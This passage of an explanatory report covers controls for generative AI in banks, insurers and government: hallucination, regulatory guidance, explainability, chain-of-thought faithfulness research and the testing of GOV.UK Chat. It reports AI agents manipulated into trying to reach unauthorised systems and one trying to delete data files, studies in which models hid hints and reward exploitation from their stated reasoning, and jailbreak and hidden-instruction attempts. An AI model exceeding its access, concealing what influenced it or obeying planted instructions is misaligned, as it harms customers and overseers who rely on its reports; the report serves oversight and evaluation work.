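# Controls for Generative AI Risks: Understanding Outputs, Detecting Bias, Finding Limits and Setting Human Supervision

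## What can go wrong with generated output, and what is a control?

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images, code or other content in response to an input. Banks use it to summarise documents and answer customers, hospitals to draft clinical notes, lawyers and some courts to search and draft, employers to sort applications, and government departments to work through correspondence. The model usually comes from an outside company, and neither that company nor the institution using it can fully explain or predict what it will write, so institutions put controls around it. A control is a rule, test, technical limit or human check meant to prevent, detect or correct a harmful output or action. Institutions have long used controls, such as requiring a second signature on a large payment, but generative AI is a new thing to control. Its problems start with how it produces text.

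### How a language model produces text

A language model is a generative model for text. It handles text as tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. The model uses everything in its input (the user's instruction, any attached documents, and whatever it has already written) to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary, then turns the scores into probabilities. Software then picks one token at random, in proportion to those probabilities, which is called sampling. It adds the token to the text and runs the model again on the longer version. This repeats until a token that marks the end of the answer is produced.

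Suppose a bank uses a model to summarise customers' complaints. A customer's letter disputes a £35 fee, and the model has so far written "The customer disputes a fee of £". It might then assign a probability of 0.90 to "35", 0.07 to "25" and 0.03 to "30" (the numbers are invented). About one run in ten would give the wrong amount, in a sentence that reads as well as the correct one.

Engineers can narrow or widen the spread with a setting called temperature. If $z_i$ is the score of token $i$ and $T$ the temperature, the probability of that token is

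$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The figures above are for $T = 1$. At $T = 0.5$ the probability of "35" rises to about 0.99, and at $T = 2$ it falls to about 0.68. At $T = 0$ the software always picks the top-scoring token. This makes the output mostly repeatable, although small differences in the order of the hardware's arithmetic can still change the result when two scores are close. If the top-scoring token is wrong, the bank gets the same wrong figure on every run.

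The errors are fluent because of how models are trained. A model first learns to predict the next token in a very large amount of text. Developers then adjust it towards answers that human raters or automatic graders prefer. Both stages make true statements more likely, often much more likely, but nothing in the sampling loop checks whether a sentence is true. Grammar is easy to learn from text, but the amount of one customer's fee is not, so a model can write fluently even when it gets the facts wrong. A false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact is usually called a hallucination.

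Longer outputs are more likely to contain errors. If each token in a 150-token summary independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance of introducing an error, about 14% of summaries would contain at least one. Real errors are not independent, because a wrong token becomes part of the input for every token after it and mistakes tend to cluster. Even so, a low error rate per token can leave errors in a worrying share of documents.

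### Adding documents and tools

Few institutions use a model on its own. A common design is retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system first finds relevant documents and then answers from them. When a complaint arrives, the system searches the bank's fee schedule, its complaints manual and perhaps the customer's account history, and places the best-matching passages in the model's input ahead of the instruction to summarise. Having the right figure in the input makes the model much more likely to produce it, but the model still samples its output and can get the figure wrong. The search can also fail, by returning last year's fee schedule or missing the relevant paragraph.

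An agent is an AI system that carries out several steps toward a goal, using tools such as databases, email or payment systems. An agent given the same complaint might open the account, work out that the fee was a mistake, issue the refund and write to the customer. A reader may notice a hallucinated sentence in a summary, but a hallucinated account number in a payment instruction can send money to the wrong account. One large life insurer found in testing that people could manipulate its agents into trying to reach systems the agents weren't authorized to use, and one agent tried to delete data files, according to DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026), a news report on new international guidance for banks and insurers.

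### One complaint, four problems

The simplest system described earlier only summarises. A customer writes that her branch closed a joint account in March, that the bank charged it a £35 overdraft fee in April, and that she has phoned twice. Near the end, she mentions that her husband died in February. The system returns the summary "Customer disputes a £35 fee and requests a refund."

Nothing in the summary is false, but it omits the bereavement, which in many banks would send the case to a specialist team. Nobody can say why it was omitted. Staff can read the letter and the instruction they wrote, but the summary came from a calculation over billions of numbers, and no engineer could point to a line of code that explains the omission. If staff ask the assistant for its reasons, it will generate a plausible explanation by the same method that produced the summary, and that explanation may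 not describe the actual cause.

On another run, the summary may be plainly wrong. It may give £25 instead of £35, or add that the branch apologised when the letter mentions no apology.

The assistant may also treat groups of people differently. A summary may change from "the customer is concerned" to "the customer is confused" when the same facts are written in the English of someone who learned it as an adult, or when the surname is changed. Each summary looks reasonable alone, so a reader can find the pattern only by comparing many of them.

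Unusual input can also cause errors. The bank probably tested the assistant on typed complaints of about a page. Eventually the assistant will receive a photograph of a handwritten letter, a chain of forty emails, a complaint that switches halfway from English to Polish, or one with a hidden instruction to mark the case as resolved. Its performance on ordinary letters is weak evidence of how it will handle these.

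A system can do well on one of the four and badly on the rest. For example, its summaries can be accurate but unexplained, or accurate on average but worse for one group. How much these failures matter depends on how the system is used. Leaving the husband out of the summary wastes only a few seconds if a complaint handler reads the whole letter anyway, but the consequences for the customer are much more serious if the summary alone decides which team gets the case. Risk managers use the term "materiality" for how much an AI use matters to customers, the public or the institution if it goes wrong.

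### Kinds of control, and who runs them

Preventive controls act before an output can do harm. The bank can keep certain kinds of complaint away from the assistant, remove names before the text reaches the model, or deny the system access to refunds. Detective controls find problems after the model has produced an output. Software can compare every sum and date in a summary with the letter, a handler can reread a weekly sample in full, and an analyst can count how often summaries leave out a death mentioned in the letter. Corrective controls limit and repair the damage. The bank can reopen the case, write to the customers it has wronged, change the instruction, or switch the assistant off and go back to doing the work by hand, provided it has kept enough people who remember how.

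The categories overlap somewhat. A person who approves each summary before it enters the file both detects the model's error and prevents harm to the customer. The distinction is still useful because prevention is especially difficult with generated text. A payments system can reject any amount above a limit, but no one can list in advance all the wrong sentences a model might write. Institutions therefore rely more on detection and on compensating controls, which they add because another control, such as a full explanation of the model, is unavailable.

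Responsibility for all this is split between the developer and the deployer. The developer, the company that built the model, chose the training data, can change the model itself and can test for general failings before release. It should document the limits it finds and warn customers before it changes anything. The deployer, the institution that uses the system, decides what the system is for, which documents it can reach, what it may do and who checks the result. Neither can do the other's job, because the developer doesn't know that the bank routes bereavement cases to a special team, and the bank will probably never see the training data. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, makes much the same distinction in law but calls the developer the "provider". A bank that retrains a bought model on its own complaints does some of the developer's work and should expect to take on some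 of the developer's duties.

### Why the older rules for models fit badly

Banks had rules for fallible models long before chatbots. From 2011 American banks worked from SR 11-7, a supervisory letter on model risk, which is the harm that can follow from decisions based on a model's output. On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation jointly replaced it with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which the Fed issued as SR 26-2. The agencies define a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn input data into "quantitative estimates".

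Much of the rest of the guidance depends on that definition. For example, if a credit model gives each of 10,000 borrowers a 2% chance of default, about 200 should default. If 400 do, the model is inaccurate, and the bank adjusts or replaces it. The agencies use the term "outcomes analysis" for comparing a model's outputs with what later happened. It is done alongside a review of the model's design and continued monitoring in use.

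No later event will show which summary of a complaint is correct, and two good handlers would write different but acceptable ones. The bank has to set its own standard by deciding what a summary must contain and having someone grade against it, so the score depends partly on the grader. Because the model samples its output, one test run per letter does not show what the next run will produce. Engineers do test the model's token probabilities against real text, but a bank learns little from this about whether a complaint summary is right. The old method works rather well for some uses, such as assigning each letter to one of eight categories, because the bank can compare the assistant's choices with those of experienced handlers.

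American Banker's opinion piece *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* goes much further, arguing that traditional validation before deployment is "nearly impossible" for the newer tools because their behaviour changes after deployment, vendors update them continuously and users apply them to jobs no developer foresaw. This is partly overstated, since a deployed language model usually changes only when the vendor replaces it, and a deployer can often keep a fixed version for a time. The article also groups fraud-detection models with generative ones, although the agencies kept non-generative AI inside their guidance. The argument about open-ended use is stronger, because a bank can validate a credit model for credit but can't validate a general assistant for every task staff might give it.

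In a footnote, the Federal Reserve and its partner agencies describe generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving" and exclude both from their guidance on governing models. They still expect a bank to use its own risk management and governance to determine suitable controls for anything the guidance does not cover. The bank must therefore work out for itself how to govern its complaint assistant.

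The exclusion removes less legal protection than it might seem to, because SR 26-2 was never binding. The agencies expect it to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and they say that failing to follow it will not lead to supervisory criticism. They reserve the right to act on violations of law, or on unsafe or unsound practices that come from poor management of model risk. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* stresses how much this leaves bankers to work out alone, especially on agents. Courts have not excluded generative AI as the agencies have, and the article cites a finding by Gallagher Re and MIT that related US lawsuits grew 978% between 2021 and 2025, though the base must have been tiny because ChatGPT only appeared in late 2022.

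It is odd that the guidance draws the line by technology and not by use. Read literally, it would no longer cover a bank's fraud detection if the bank replaced a conventional classifier with a generative model doing the same job. More may follow, since the OCC (2026) announced when the revision came out that the three agencies planned a request for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI.

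A good part of SR 26-2 would suit the complaint assistant well, because it doesn't require the output to be a number. The agencies want "effective challenge", meaning criticism from experts who are independent enough to be objective and have the standing to get something changed. They accept that a bank may sometimes need to use a model before validation is complete, and suggest limiting its use or monitoring it more closely in the meantime. For models bought from vendors, they acknowledge that the vendor may withhold code, data and methodology, but still want the bank to validate and monitor the product.

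### Guidance that does cover generative AI

The best-known earlier attempt, also American, is the Generative AI Profile, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a standards agency in the US Department of Commerce, published in July 2024 as a companion to its general framework for managing AI risk. The profile lists 12 risks that generative AI creates or worsens, including "confabulation" (NIST's word for hallucination), harmful bias, and problems in how people interact with AI systems, such as trusting them too much. It suggests about 200 voluntary actions to address these risks. The profile came out of a 2023 executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025, and in July 2025 the White House told NIST to revise the parent framework and remove its references to misinformation, diversity and climate change. The profile itself was unchanged at the end of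 2025, and it is unclear whether NIST has revised it since. The 2024 version predates the spread of agents and is now most useful as history and as a source of vocabulary.

Financial institutions have newer guidance from the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities and international standard-setters. Its decisions are not binding. On 10 June 2026, the FSB published *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) for consultation, proposing 12 practices and taking comments until 22 July. It published the final report on 15 October 2026. DIGIT reported that day that the final report still had 12 practices, and that the FSB had added material on agents, documentation, transparency and third-party risk.

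Four of the practices concern the whole organisation. Senior leaders should set the direction for AI and oversee it, someone should be accountable for each part of the work, the institution's existing risk management should cover AI risks, and the arrangements should change as the technology does. The other eight apply to a particular system throughout its life. The institution should assess the risk and importance of the use, choose a suitable technology, manage the data, find out how the system reaches its outputs (or add controls where this isn't possible), test and monitor performance, keep human supervision in proportion to the risk, defend against cyberattacks, and manage its dependence on outside suppliers.

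Unlike the American agencies, the Financial Stability Board (FSB) wrote expressly with generative and agentic AI in mind. Its June text offers a menu of practices and says it is not meant to set an international standard. It tells smaller institutions and those with low-risk uses to apply only the practices relevant to them, modified where necessary. It also warns that following the practices does not exempt anyone from local law, and that avoiding AI has risks too, for instance in detecting fraud. This flexibility lets both a global bank and a small insurer use the menu, but it also leaves the bank with the complaint assistant to decide for itself how many errors like the missing husband it will accept.

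## Can an institution find out why a model gave a particular output?

Suppose the bank wants to know why its complaint assistant left the husband's death out of the summary. A local explanation would account for that one summary, while a global explanation would describe how the assistant behaves across letters in general. The bank could have either without the other. For example, a test on a thousand letters might show that the assistant tends to drop facts from the last paragraph, but the bank still wouldn't know whether that tendency caused this omission.

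The Financial Stability Board (FSB) draws this distinction in its June 2026 text. It separates both kinds of explanation from transparency, which is how far appropriate information about a system reaches the people who need it. Even if a vendor published its training data, its code and every number in the model, the vendor and the bank might still not understand how the model turned a given letter into a given summary.

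Some models are easy to explain. A small decision tree is a set of if-then rules, and anyone can follow one applicant's path through it. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025) calls such models inherently interpretable. The paper comes from the Financial Stability Institute, the part of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) that works with financial supervisors. It cites research suggesting that people can follow only about seven rules, so even a tree becomes unreadable as it grows. For a language model with billions of parameters, an institution has to use techniques that analyse the model after it has produced its output.

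### Measuring how much each input mattered

SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) divides a model's output among its inputs, using a rule from game theory for sharing a payout among players who earned it together. In an invented example, a credit model puts an applicant's risk of default at 10% with no information about her, 16% given only her high debts, 20% given only a missed payment, and 32% given both. The debts add 6 points if they are included first and 12 if they are included second, so SHAP assigns them the average, 9. The missed payment adds 10 or 16 points, for an average of 13. Together they account for the whole rise of 22 points.

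In general, if $N$ is the set of $n$ inputs and $v(S)$ is the output when the model has only the inputs in $S$, the share of input $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr)$$

The fraction is the proportion of all possible orderings in which exactly the inputs in $S$ come before $i$.

SHAP is awkward to apply to a letter because it divides up a number, and a summary isn't a number. The bank could use the probability the model gave its summary, but that would account for what the summary contains and explain little about what it lacks. To study the omission, an analyst would have to measure how often the summaries mention the death, and then see which parts of the letter raise or lower that rate.

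The next obstacle is the amount of computation. An exact calculation needs the output for every subset of the inputs, and $n$ inputs have $2^n$ subsets. Three inputs have 8 subsets, while a 300-word letter has about $2 \times 10^{90}$. Software therefore estimates the shares from a sample of subsets, or treats whole sentences as the inputs. Ten sentences have only 1,024 subsets, but each subset needs several runs because the assistant samples its output. At 20 runs each, the bank would run the model about 20,000 times to explain one summary.

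The result is also hard to interpret. Staff get 300 numbers, one share for each word, and a word's effect can depend on the words around it. For example, "passed" means something different in "passed away" and "passed to your branch". Deleting words also produces garbled text unlike any letter a customer would send, so the shares partly reflect how the assistant handles nonsense. A related technique, LIME, makes slightly altered copies of an input and fits a simple model to the outputs. It has the same problem with garbled text.

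A counterfactual explanation identifies the smallest change to the input that would change the output. This method suits letters better, because staff can choose changes that keep the letter sounding natural. They might move the sentence about the husband to the first paragraph and run each version 20 times. If the death appears in 3 summaries of the original and 19 of the altered letter, its position affects whether the assistant reports it. The bank still will not know what happened inside the assistant, but it can rewrite its instruction to say that a bereavement must be reported wherever it appears in the letter.

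Pérez-Cruz and colleagues list several weaknesses of these techniques. An explanation may not match the model's decision, a small change in the input can produce a very different explanation, and there is no generally accepted way to measure whether an explanation is correct or complete. The FSB advises institutions to combine two or more methods where appropriate. Agreement between SHAP and LIME would be only mild reassurance, though, because both work by changing the input and could be wrong in the same way.

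### Looking inside the model

Interpretability researchers study the model's calculation directly. They look for patterns of activity in the network that correspond to recognisable ideas, such as a death or a bank charge, and estimate how strongly each pattern affects later ones. They can then suppress a pattern and see whether the output changes, which is better evidence of a cause than any description. For the complaint, this might show that the model represented the death but gave more weight to the fee, or that it never represented the death. These two faults probably need different repairs.

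In the example best known in finance circles, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) used what they call attribution graphs to trace some of the intermediate steps between one prompt and one response in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues describe this as a glimpse into the model. For now, it is mainly a tool for developers. It requires access to the model's internals, which a bank doesn't have when it uses a vendor's closed model. A bank running an open-weight model, whose parameters the developer has published, could try such methods, but it would need specialists and couldn't realistically do this for every disputed complaint.

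### Asking the model, and reading its reasoning

The easiest method is to ask the assistant why it left out the death, but its answer is also generated text and may miss the real cause. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes early evidence from Turpin and colleagues, who added features to prompts to push models towards particular answers, such as a suggestion from a supposed expert. The models changed their answers but didn't mention these features in their explanations.

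Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text is more likely to explain the answer than anything written afterwards, because it becomes part of the input the model uses to produce the answer. However, the rest of the input also influences the answer directly, and the reasoning may not mention all of it.

A branch manager might add a note to the complaint file saying that this customer "always tries this". The assistant might then recommend rejecting the complaint because of the note, but cite only the fee schedule in its written reasoning. A supervisor would find that reasoning sensible, but it wouldn't be a faithful explanation, meaning one that reports what actually influenced the output.

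### Testing faithfulness with hints

Nobody can look up the true cause of an ordinary answer, so researchers plant a cause and check whether the model's stated reasoning acknowledges it. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) describes a simple version of this test. Experimenters ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with an added line saying that a Stanford professor favours a different option, chosen at random. They keep only the cases where the model switches to the professor's option, since the hint very probably caused the switch. The faithfulness score is the share of those cases in which the reasoning acknowledges the hint.

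Anthropic published the best-known experiment of this kind in 2025, as *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*. By Young's account, Chen and colleagues used six types of hint and found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had influenced it only 25% of the time, compared with 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Unfaithful reasoning tended to be longer than faithful reasoning, so length isn't a sign that reasoning is faithful. Further training that rewarded correct answers raised these rates modestly before they levelled off. When training led models to exploit hints to collect rewards, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

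Young repeated the test in March 2026 on 12 open-weight models, including several released in late 2025 and early 2026. The test used the same six types of hint, with 300 questions from MMLU (broad exam questions) and 198 from GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions). The hints changed the answer in 10,276 of 41,832 runs. Young set the temperature to zero, which removes most of the random variation that could be mistaken for the effect of a hint.

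The scores ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training method predicted its score better than its size did. Across all the models, the reasoning acknowledged hints that appealed to consistency only 35.5% of the time, and "sycophancy" hints, which test whether a model goes along with an answer that someone else suggests, 53.9% of the time. The second figure is a concern for the bank because the manager's note in the complaint file is a similar kind of hint.

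Some of DeepSeek's rise from 39% to 89.9% may be progress, but different graders produced the two figures. Deciding whether a passage "acknowledges" a hint takes judgement. In related work on the same 10,276 cases, Young found that three grading methods gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. On sycophancy hints, agreement between graders fell as low as 0.06, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A bank comparing vendors' faithfulness scores should therefore first ask who graded them and how.

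In Young's keyword count, the hint appeared in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only about 28.6% of their final answers. Young takes this to mean that the models recognise the influence and suppress it. That seems a bit strong, because answers are usually much shorter than the reasoning, so some of the gap may be ordinary omission. Still, staff who see only the answer or a vendor's summary of the reasoning have much less evidence of what influenced the answer than someone who can read the reasoning itself.

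Researchers disagree about what these tests measure. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. An explanation can leave something out and still be accurate in what it includes, but for the customer whose complaint failed because of the manager's note, an incomplete explanation is about as bad as a false one. The paper's experiments used models of three to eight billion parameters, so they provide little evidence about the largest systems. Young also cites an argument by Baker and colleagues that reasoning can be useful for monitoring even when it is an imperfect record. That seems right for detecting problems. If the assistant writes that it will ignore the fee schedule, staff should act on it. But they would be wrong to treat reasoning that shows no problems as proof that nothing else influenced the answer.

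### Recording what an agent did

An agent that issues refunds leaves more evidence than an assistant that writes summaries. The software around it can log each document it opened, each tool it called and each payment it made. The FSB recommends examining these intermediate steps as well as the final result. Its two levels of explanation also apply to agents, since many logs together show the steps an agent usually takes, and a single log shows the steps that led to a particular refund.

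Such a log can show that the agent never opened the account history before it refused a refund. This is often the most useful fact in an investigation, and it doesn't depend on the model's explanation of its own behavior, as long as ordinary software wrote the log. But many logs also contain the agent's stated reasons for each step, which are generated text with all the weaknesses described above. The bank should store these reasons separately from the recorded events, or at least label them, so that an investigator doesn't mistake them for events.

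### Who needs the explanation?

A borrower who is refused a loan wants to know whether the lender made a mistake and what would change the decision. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest that a counterfactual may serve a layperson best, such as telling an applicant that the lender would have approved her mortgage if her average debt had been 15% lower. They also quote a SHAP-style explanation from insurance supervisors, in which a customer learns that driving history had a 40% impact on the premium. This is less helpful than it looks because it omits which part of the history counted and what the premium would otherwise have been.

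Auditors have less use for either. They need to establish which version of the model ran, with what instruction, documents and settings, who approved the result, and whether the institution treated similar cases alike. They can get most of this from good records, even if nobody understands the model. Engineers want a cause they can change. Learning that the assistant neglects final paragraphs would not comfort the widow, but it helps an engineer more than a polished account of one letter.

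Supervisors have to judge institutions' explanations from outside, with few tools of their own. The BIS Innovation Hub's *Project Noor* aims to build a prototype that supervisors can use to check a model's transparency, fairness and robustness. It would show which factors influenced a decision and how sensitive the decision is to changes in them. The Hub's Hong Kong centre leads the project with the Hong Kong Monetary Authority and Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, and the FSB also lists the Saudi Central Bank as a partner.

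The BIS Innovation Hub listed the project as ongoing in August 2025, and the FSB still described the prototype as forthcoming in June 2026. The project doesn't aim to set standards, and institutions remain responsible for explaining their own models. Its published examples are mortgage approvals, card limits and fraud flags, which each involve a definite decision to explain. It is unclear whether the tools will help with free text.

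### Could a generated rationale satisfy the law?

Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 and Regulation B, which implements it, an American lender that refuses credit must state its specific reasons or tell the applicant of the right to request them. It can't simply say that the applicant fell short of its internal standards. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has warned lenders that they must give "specific and accurate reasons" even when they use complex AI, according to the InvestmentNews opinion piece *Explaining the unexplainable*. The duty comes from the statute and the regulation, so it would remain even if the Bureau withdrew its warning.

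Suppose a lender uses a generative model to read each application, recommend a decision and write the reasons. For one refusal, it writes that the applicant's income is too low for the loan and that she missed two payments last year. Language models are good at producing specific reasons like these, but the reasons may be inaccurate, because the recommendation may have depended on something else, such as an odd phrase in her covering letter.

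The lender can test the rationale by raising the income in the application, removing the missed payments and running the model, say, 20 times. If the model still recommends refusal in most runs, the stated reasons can't be the whole explanation. If it recommends approval, the rationale has some support, although an unstated factor may still have contributed. The lender has to change the two facts together as well as separately, because either alone might be enough for a refusal, in which case correcting only one would make no difference.

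Without a check of this kind, the rationale is a poor basis for a legal notice. Even the best model in Young's test failed to acknowledge the hint in about one in ten of the answers that the hint influenced. Exam questions differ from loan applications, so the rate won't carry over exactly, but the lender would have no better figure of its own. A generated rationale could therefore meet the duty only if the lender has separate evidence that the stated reasons are the real ones.

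It is easier to design the system so that nobody has to explain the model's output. A lender can use the generative model to extract the income, debts and missed payments from the documents, have staff or software compare these with the originals, and base the decision on a conventional scorecard. The lender then takes its reasons from the scorecard. Young describes a research method built on the same idea, in which a model translates a question into computer code and a program then works out the answer, so the code shows the steps actually taken. The method doesn't extend to open-ended reasoning that nobody can translate into code, and a lender that wants a model's overall impression of an applicant will have the same problem.

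### When explanation falls short

If an institution can't explain a system well enough, the FSB recommends compensating controls. The institution can restrict what the system may do, compare it with a rival model, try extreme inputs, tighten its data governance, validate more extensively and have people examine the outputs more closely.

The FSB gives the example of an insurer that wants to use a language model in the first stage of processing claims. The vendor admits that it doesn't fully understand how the model arrives at its outputs. The insurer has the model answer from its own insurance documents and turns on a feature that shows the model's reasoning. It knows from recent research that this reasoning may not match what the model did, so it adds controls that don't depend on the feature. Only some claims adjusters get the system, a qualified person checks each output before use, and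 nothing the model writes goes directly to a customer. Before expanding its use, the insurer must run further tests, including tests of whether the outputs stay within a certain range.

These precautions are sensible. They make a bad output less likely, or less likely to do harm, but none of them explains why the model gave a particular output. The insurer can still give a claimant reasons if an adjuster really makes the decision, because the reasons are then the adjuster's own. If the adjuster accepts whatever the model proposes, the claimant is no better off than the refused borrower.

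Pérez-Cruz and colleagues point out that existing rules on model risk rate opaque models as riskier and therefore require the most explanation for the models that are hardest to explain. They suggest that regulators could waive part of the requirement where a complex model performs "unambiguously and significantly better" than simpler ones and falls only a little short on explainability. In return, the institution would test repeatedly whether the outputs stay consistent, install automatic cut-offs for extreme situations and, for high-impact uses, be ready to stop using the model quickly.

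This trade-off is reasonable for a fraud detector, because a bank can eventually count its hits and misses. It is harder to apply to generated text, where there is often no single correct output and therefore no clear way to show that one system is much better than another. Large language models may also fall well short on explainability. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues themselves say that this may confine the models to low-risk activities.

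If compensating controls can't reduce the risk to a level the institution accepts, the FSB's advice in its June text is to consider a more explainable system, or one that doesn't use AI, even if it performs worse. According to DIGIT's summary, the final October version also calls for institutions to favour explainable models where appropriate. For the complaint assistant, the alternative might be a plain word search that sends any letter containing "died", "funeral" or "widow" to the bereavement team before the assistant sees it. It would miss a customer who writes that she lost her husband in February, and it would wrongly flag a complaint about a phone battery that died. But staff could see the cause of either mistake in seconds and add a word to the list.

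## How can an institution check whether an answer is true?

To check whether an answer is true, an institution has to compare it with something else, such as a document, an expert's answer, or the model's other attempts at the same question. Even a complete explanation of why the model gave the answer wouldn't show that it is true. GOV.UK Chat, the British government's public assistant, is a good example because its developers have published a lot about how it works and how they test it. People ask it about tax, benefits, visas or driving, and it answers from the guidance on GOV.UK, the government's website. The Government Digital Service, which runs the site, quietly released the assistant to users of the GOV.UK phone app in March 2026 and officially launched it on 14 May.

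### From question to answer

Suppose a user types "I'm 70. Can I get help with heating?" *GOV.UK Chat*, a record of the pilot version that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published in October 2025, describes how the system checks the question. Ordinary software first searches it for anything formatted like a phone number, an email address or a payment card number. If the software finds one, it rejects the question and tells the user. This filter recognises only formats, so it would miss a sentence about a neighbour's dementia. A language model also checks whether the question is a jailbreak, an attempt to trick the system into an inappropriate or harmful response.

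Next, a model routes the question by identifying what the user seems to want and selecting one of a fixed set of response strategies. The assistant responds to a greeting with a greeting, and if the user requests personal advice, it explains that it can't give any. It can ask the user to clarify an ambiguous question. Questions that government guidance can answer go on to retrieval.

To prepare for retrieval, software cuts the guidance pages into sections, keeps the headings attached, and turns each section into a long list of numbers that represents its meaning. In October 2025, about 100,000 pages produced about 700,000 sections. When a user asks a question, the software converts it in the same way and finds the sections whose numbers are closest, so it can match a question about "heating" to a page that mentions only "fuel". It then reorders the results to favour more current and relevant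 kinds of page, as the Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) explains.

The model that writes the answer receives the question and the best-matching sections. Its instructions are to use only GOV.UK guidance and to cite the content it uses. If the guidance covers only part of the question, the assistant gives a partial answer and points to the most relevant page.

Before the user sees an answer, another call to a language model compares the draft with a numbered list of rules and reports which ones it breaks. *Output guardrails* (2024) records that the developers added this check that year, after testers exposed problems that better instructions probably couldn't fix. *GOV.UK Chat Guardrails*, the developers' documentation, lists personal data, political rhetoric and advice on anything illegal among the things the rules exclude. These examples all concern the kind of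 content in an answer, so an answer that gives the wrong benefit rate could still follow these rules. The team therefore needs other ways to find out whether answers are true.

### Six criteria and three kinds of evaluation

The Government Digital Service assesses the assistant on six criteria:

- **Groundedness:** the answer strictly follows the guidance that the system retrieved.
- **Relevance and answer rate:** the answer addresses the question, and the system handles questions outside its scope correctly.
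- **Factual accuracy:** every fact agrees with GOV.UK.
- **Factual completeness:** the answer includes all the necessary details.
- **Reliability:** performance and answers stay consistent.
- **Reputational safety:** the system limits the risk of inappropriate or inaccurate content.

Each new version is meant to improve at least one of these without making another worse. This is hard because a system that declines more questions usually makes fewer errors but has a lower answer rate.

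The team uses three kinds of evaluation. In automated evaluation, software runs the assistant on stored questions and compares the results with ideal answers, often with the help of an LLM judge, a large language model that grades an AI system's outputs. The team can repeat this after every change, but it covers only the questions someone thought to include. In manual evaluation, content designers and subject experts read and score real conversations, and outside testers try to make the system misbehave. Experts can notice a fault nobody anticipated, but they can't read every conversation. Automated live monitoring covers the questions people actually ask and flags possible problems for staff to review. It has no ideal answer to compare with a new question, so it may miss a fluent, plausible mistake.

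### What "90% accurate" meant

The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (March 2026) reported on two public pilots in which more than 10,000 people asked about 26,000 questions. Accuracy had risen from 76% at the earliest benchmark to 90%, and the assistant answered 88% of the questions within its scope. The team counted 508 jailbreak attempts during the pilots and reported that its safeguards blocked them all.

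Assessors called an answer "accurate" only if it met all the standards of GOV.UK's published content. Under this strict test, an answer that correctly explained how to apply for a benefit but omitted the deadline could fail. The team found that many inaccurate answers covered only part of the question. The assistant is designed to give partial answers where the guidance is thin, which probably adds to their number. The 10% failure rate therefore shouldn't be read as the rate at which the assistant invented information, though incomplete answers may still be harmful.

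An institution has to read the accuracy score and the answer rate together. If the 90% applies only to the answers given, then out of 100 questions within scope, about 79 got an accurate answer, 9 got a flawed one and 12 got none. Even 9% matters at national scale. According to Think Digital Partners' *GOV.UK gets conversational as government launches AI chatbot* (2026), some government call centres handle around 100,000 calls a day, and internal research suggested that the assistant could answer up to half of routine enquiries. At 10,000 questions a day, 9% would be 900 flawed answers.

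In the app pilot, the team reviewed answers to 1,338 questions within scope. With a sample of that size, a 90% score has a margin of error of less than two percentage points. The choice of questions and graders creates more doubt, particularly because the team used automated tools as well as experts to assess accuracy. The team says both its own work and better underlying models raised the score from 76%, but it does not separate their effects.

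The jailbreaking result is encouraging, but it covers only the 508 attempts that the software or the staff recognised. A trick that got past both would look like an ordinary conversation in the records. According to DSIT's record, outside testers found the assistant resilient but said that nobody could guarantee that every attempt would fail.

### Results since the launch

At the official launch, the Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026) reported that more than 7,800 people had asked over 15,000 questions since 26 March, and that performance matched the recent pilot. It gave no new accuracy score, and neither did *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (2026), the Service's August post about the warnings and source links that users see.

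Outside tests have been small but revealing. In *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026), the Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG), which publishes tax guidance for the public, describes questions it asked the assistant in May. The assistant did well when asked whether someone with £5,000 of bank interest needs to file a tax return. But when asked about giving a house to a sister, it said no capital gains tax would be due. That is wrong as a general answer, because tax law usually treats such a gift as a sale at market value.

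LITRG also asked whether someone with a pension of £33,000 had to repay a winter fuel payment. The assistant's answer began with an unqualified "No". The charge applies to people whose total taxable income exceeds £35,000, so £3,000 of rent or wages could change the answer. The assistant suggested checking the threshold further down, but someone who read only the first line would miss it. LITRG's results suggested an accuracy below 90% on tax, although its sample was much smaller than the government's.

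The consumer organisation Which? found similar gaps. When asked about rental income, the assistant correctly explained the £1,000 tax-free allowance but didn't mention that landlords must choose between the allowance and deducting their actual expenses. Public Sector Network's *The model is not the service* recounts a case about tax-free childcare that The Times reported. A user asked what would happen if an income of £99,000 rose by £1,000, and the assistant replied that the user would stay eligible because no upper limit applied at that level. The conclusion may have been right, since eligibility ends only when adjusted net income goes over £100,000. But the answer left out that limit, and a small bonus later in the year could have ended the family's entitlement.

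### How a grounded answer can mislead

Groundedness is the degree to which an answer is supported by the documents the system was given. An answer can be fully supported by those documents and still mislead. Suppose a government page describes a benefit called the Winter Warmth Grant. Its "What you'll get" section states that people aged 66 or over can get £300 and must apply by 31 March. Its "Who cannot claim" section states that nobody can get the grant if someone they live with already receives it.

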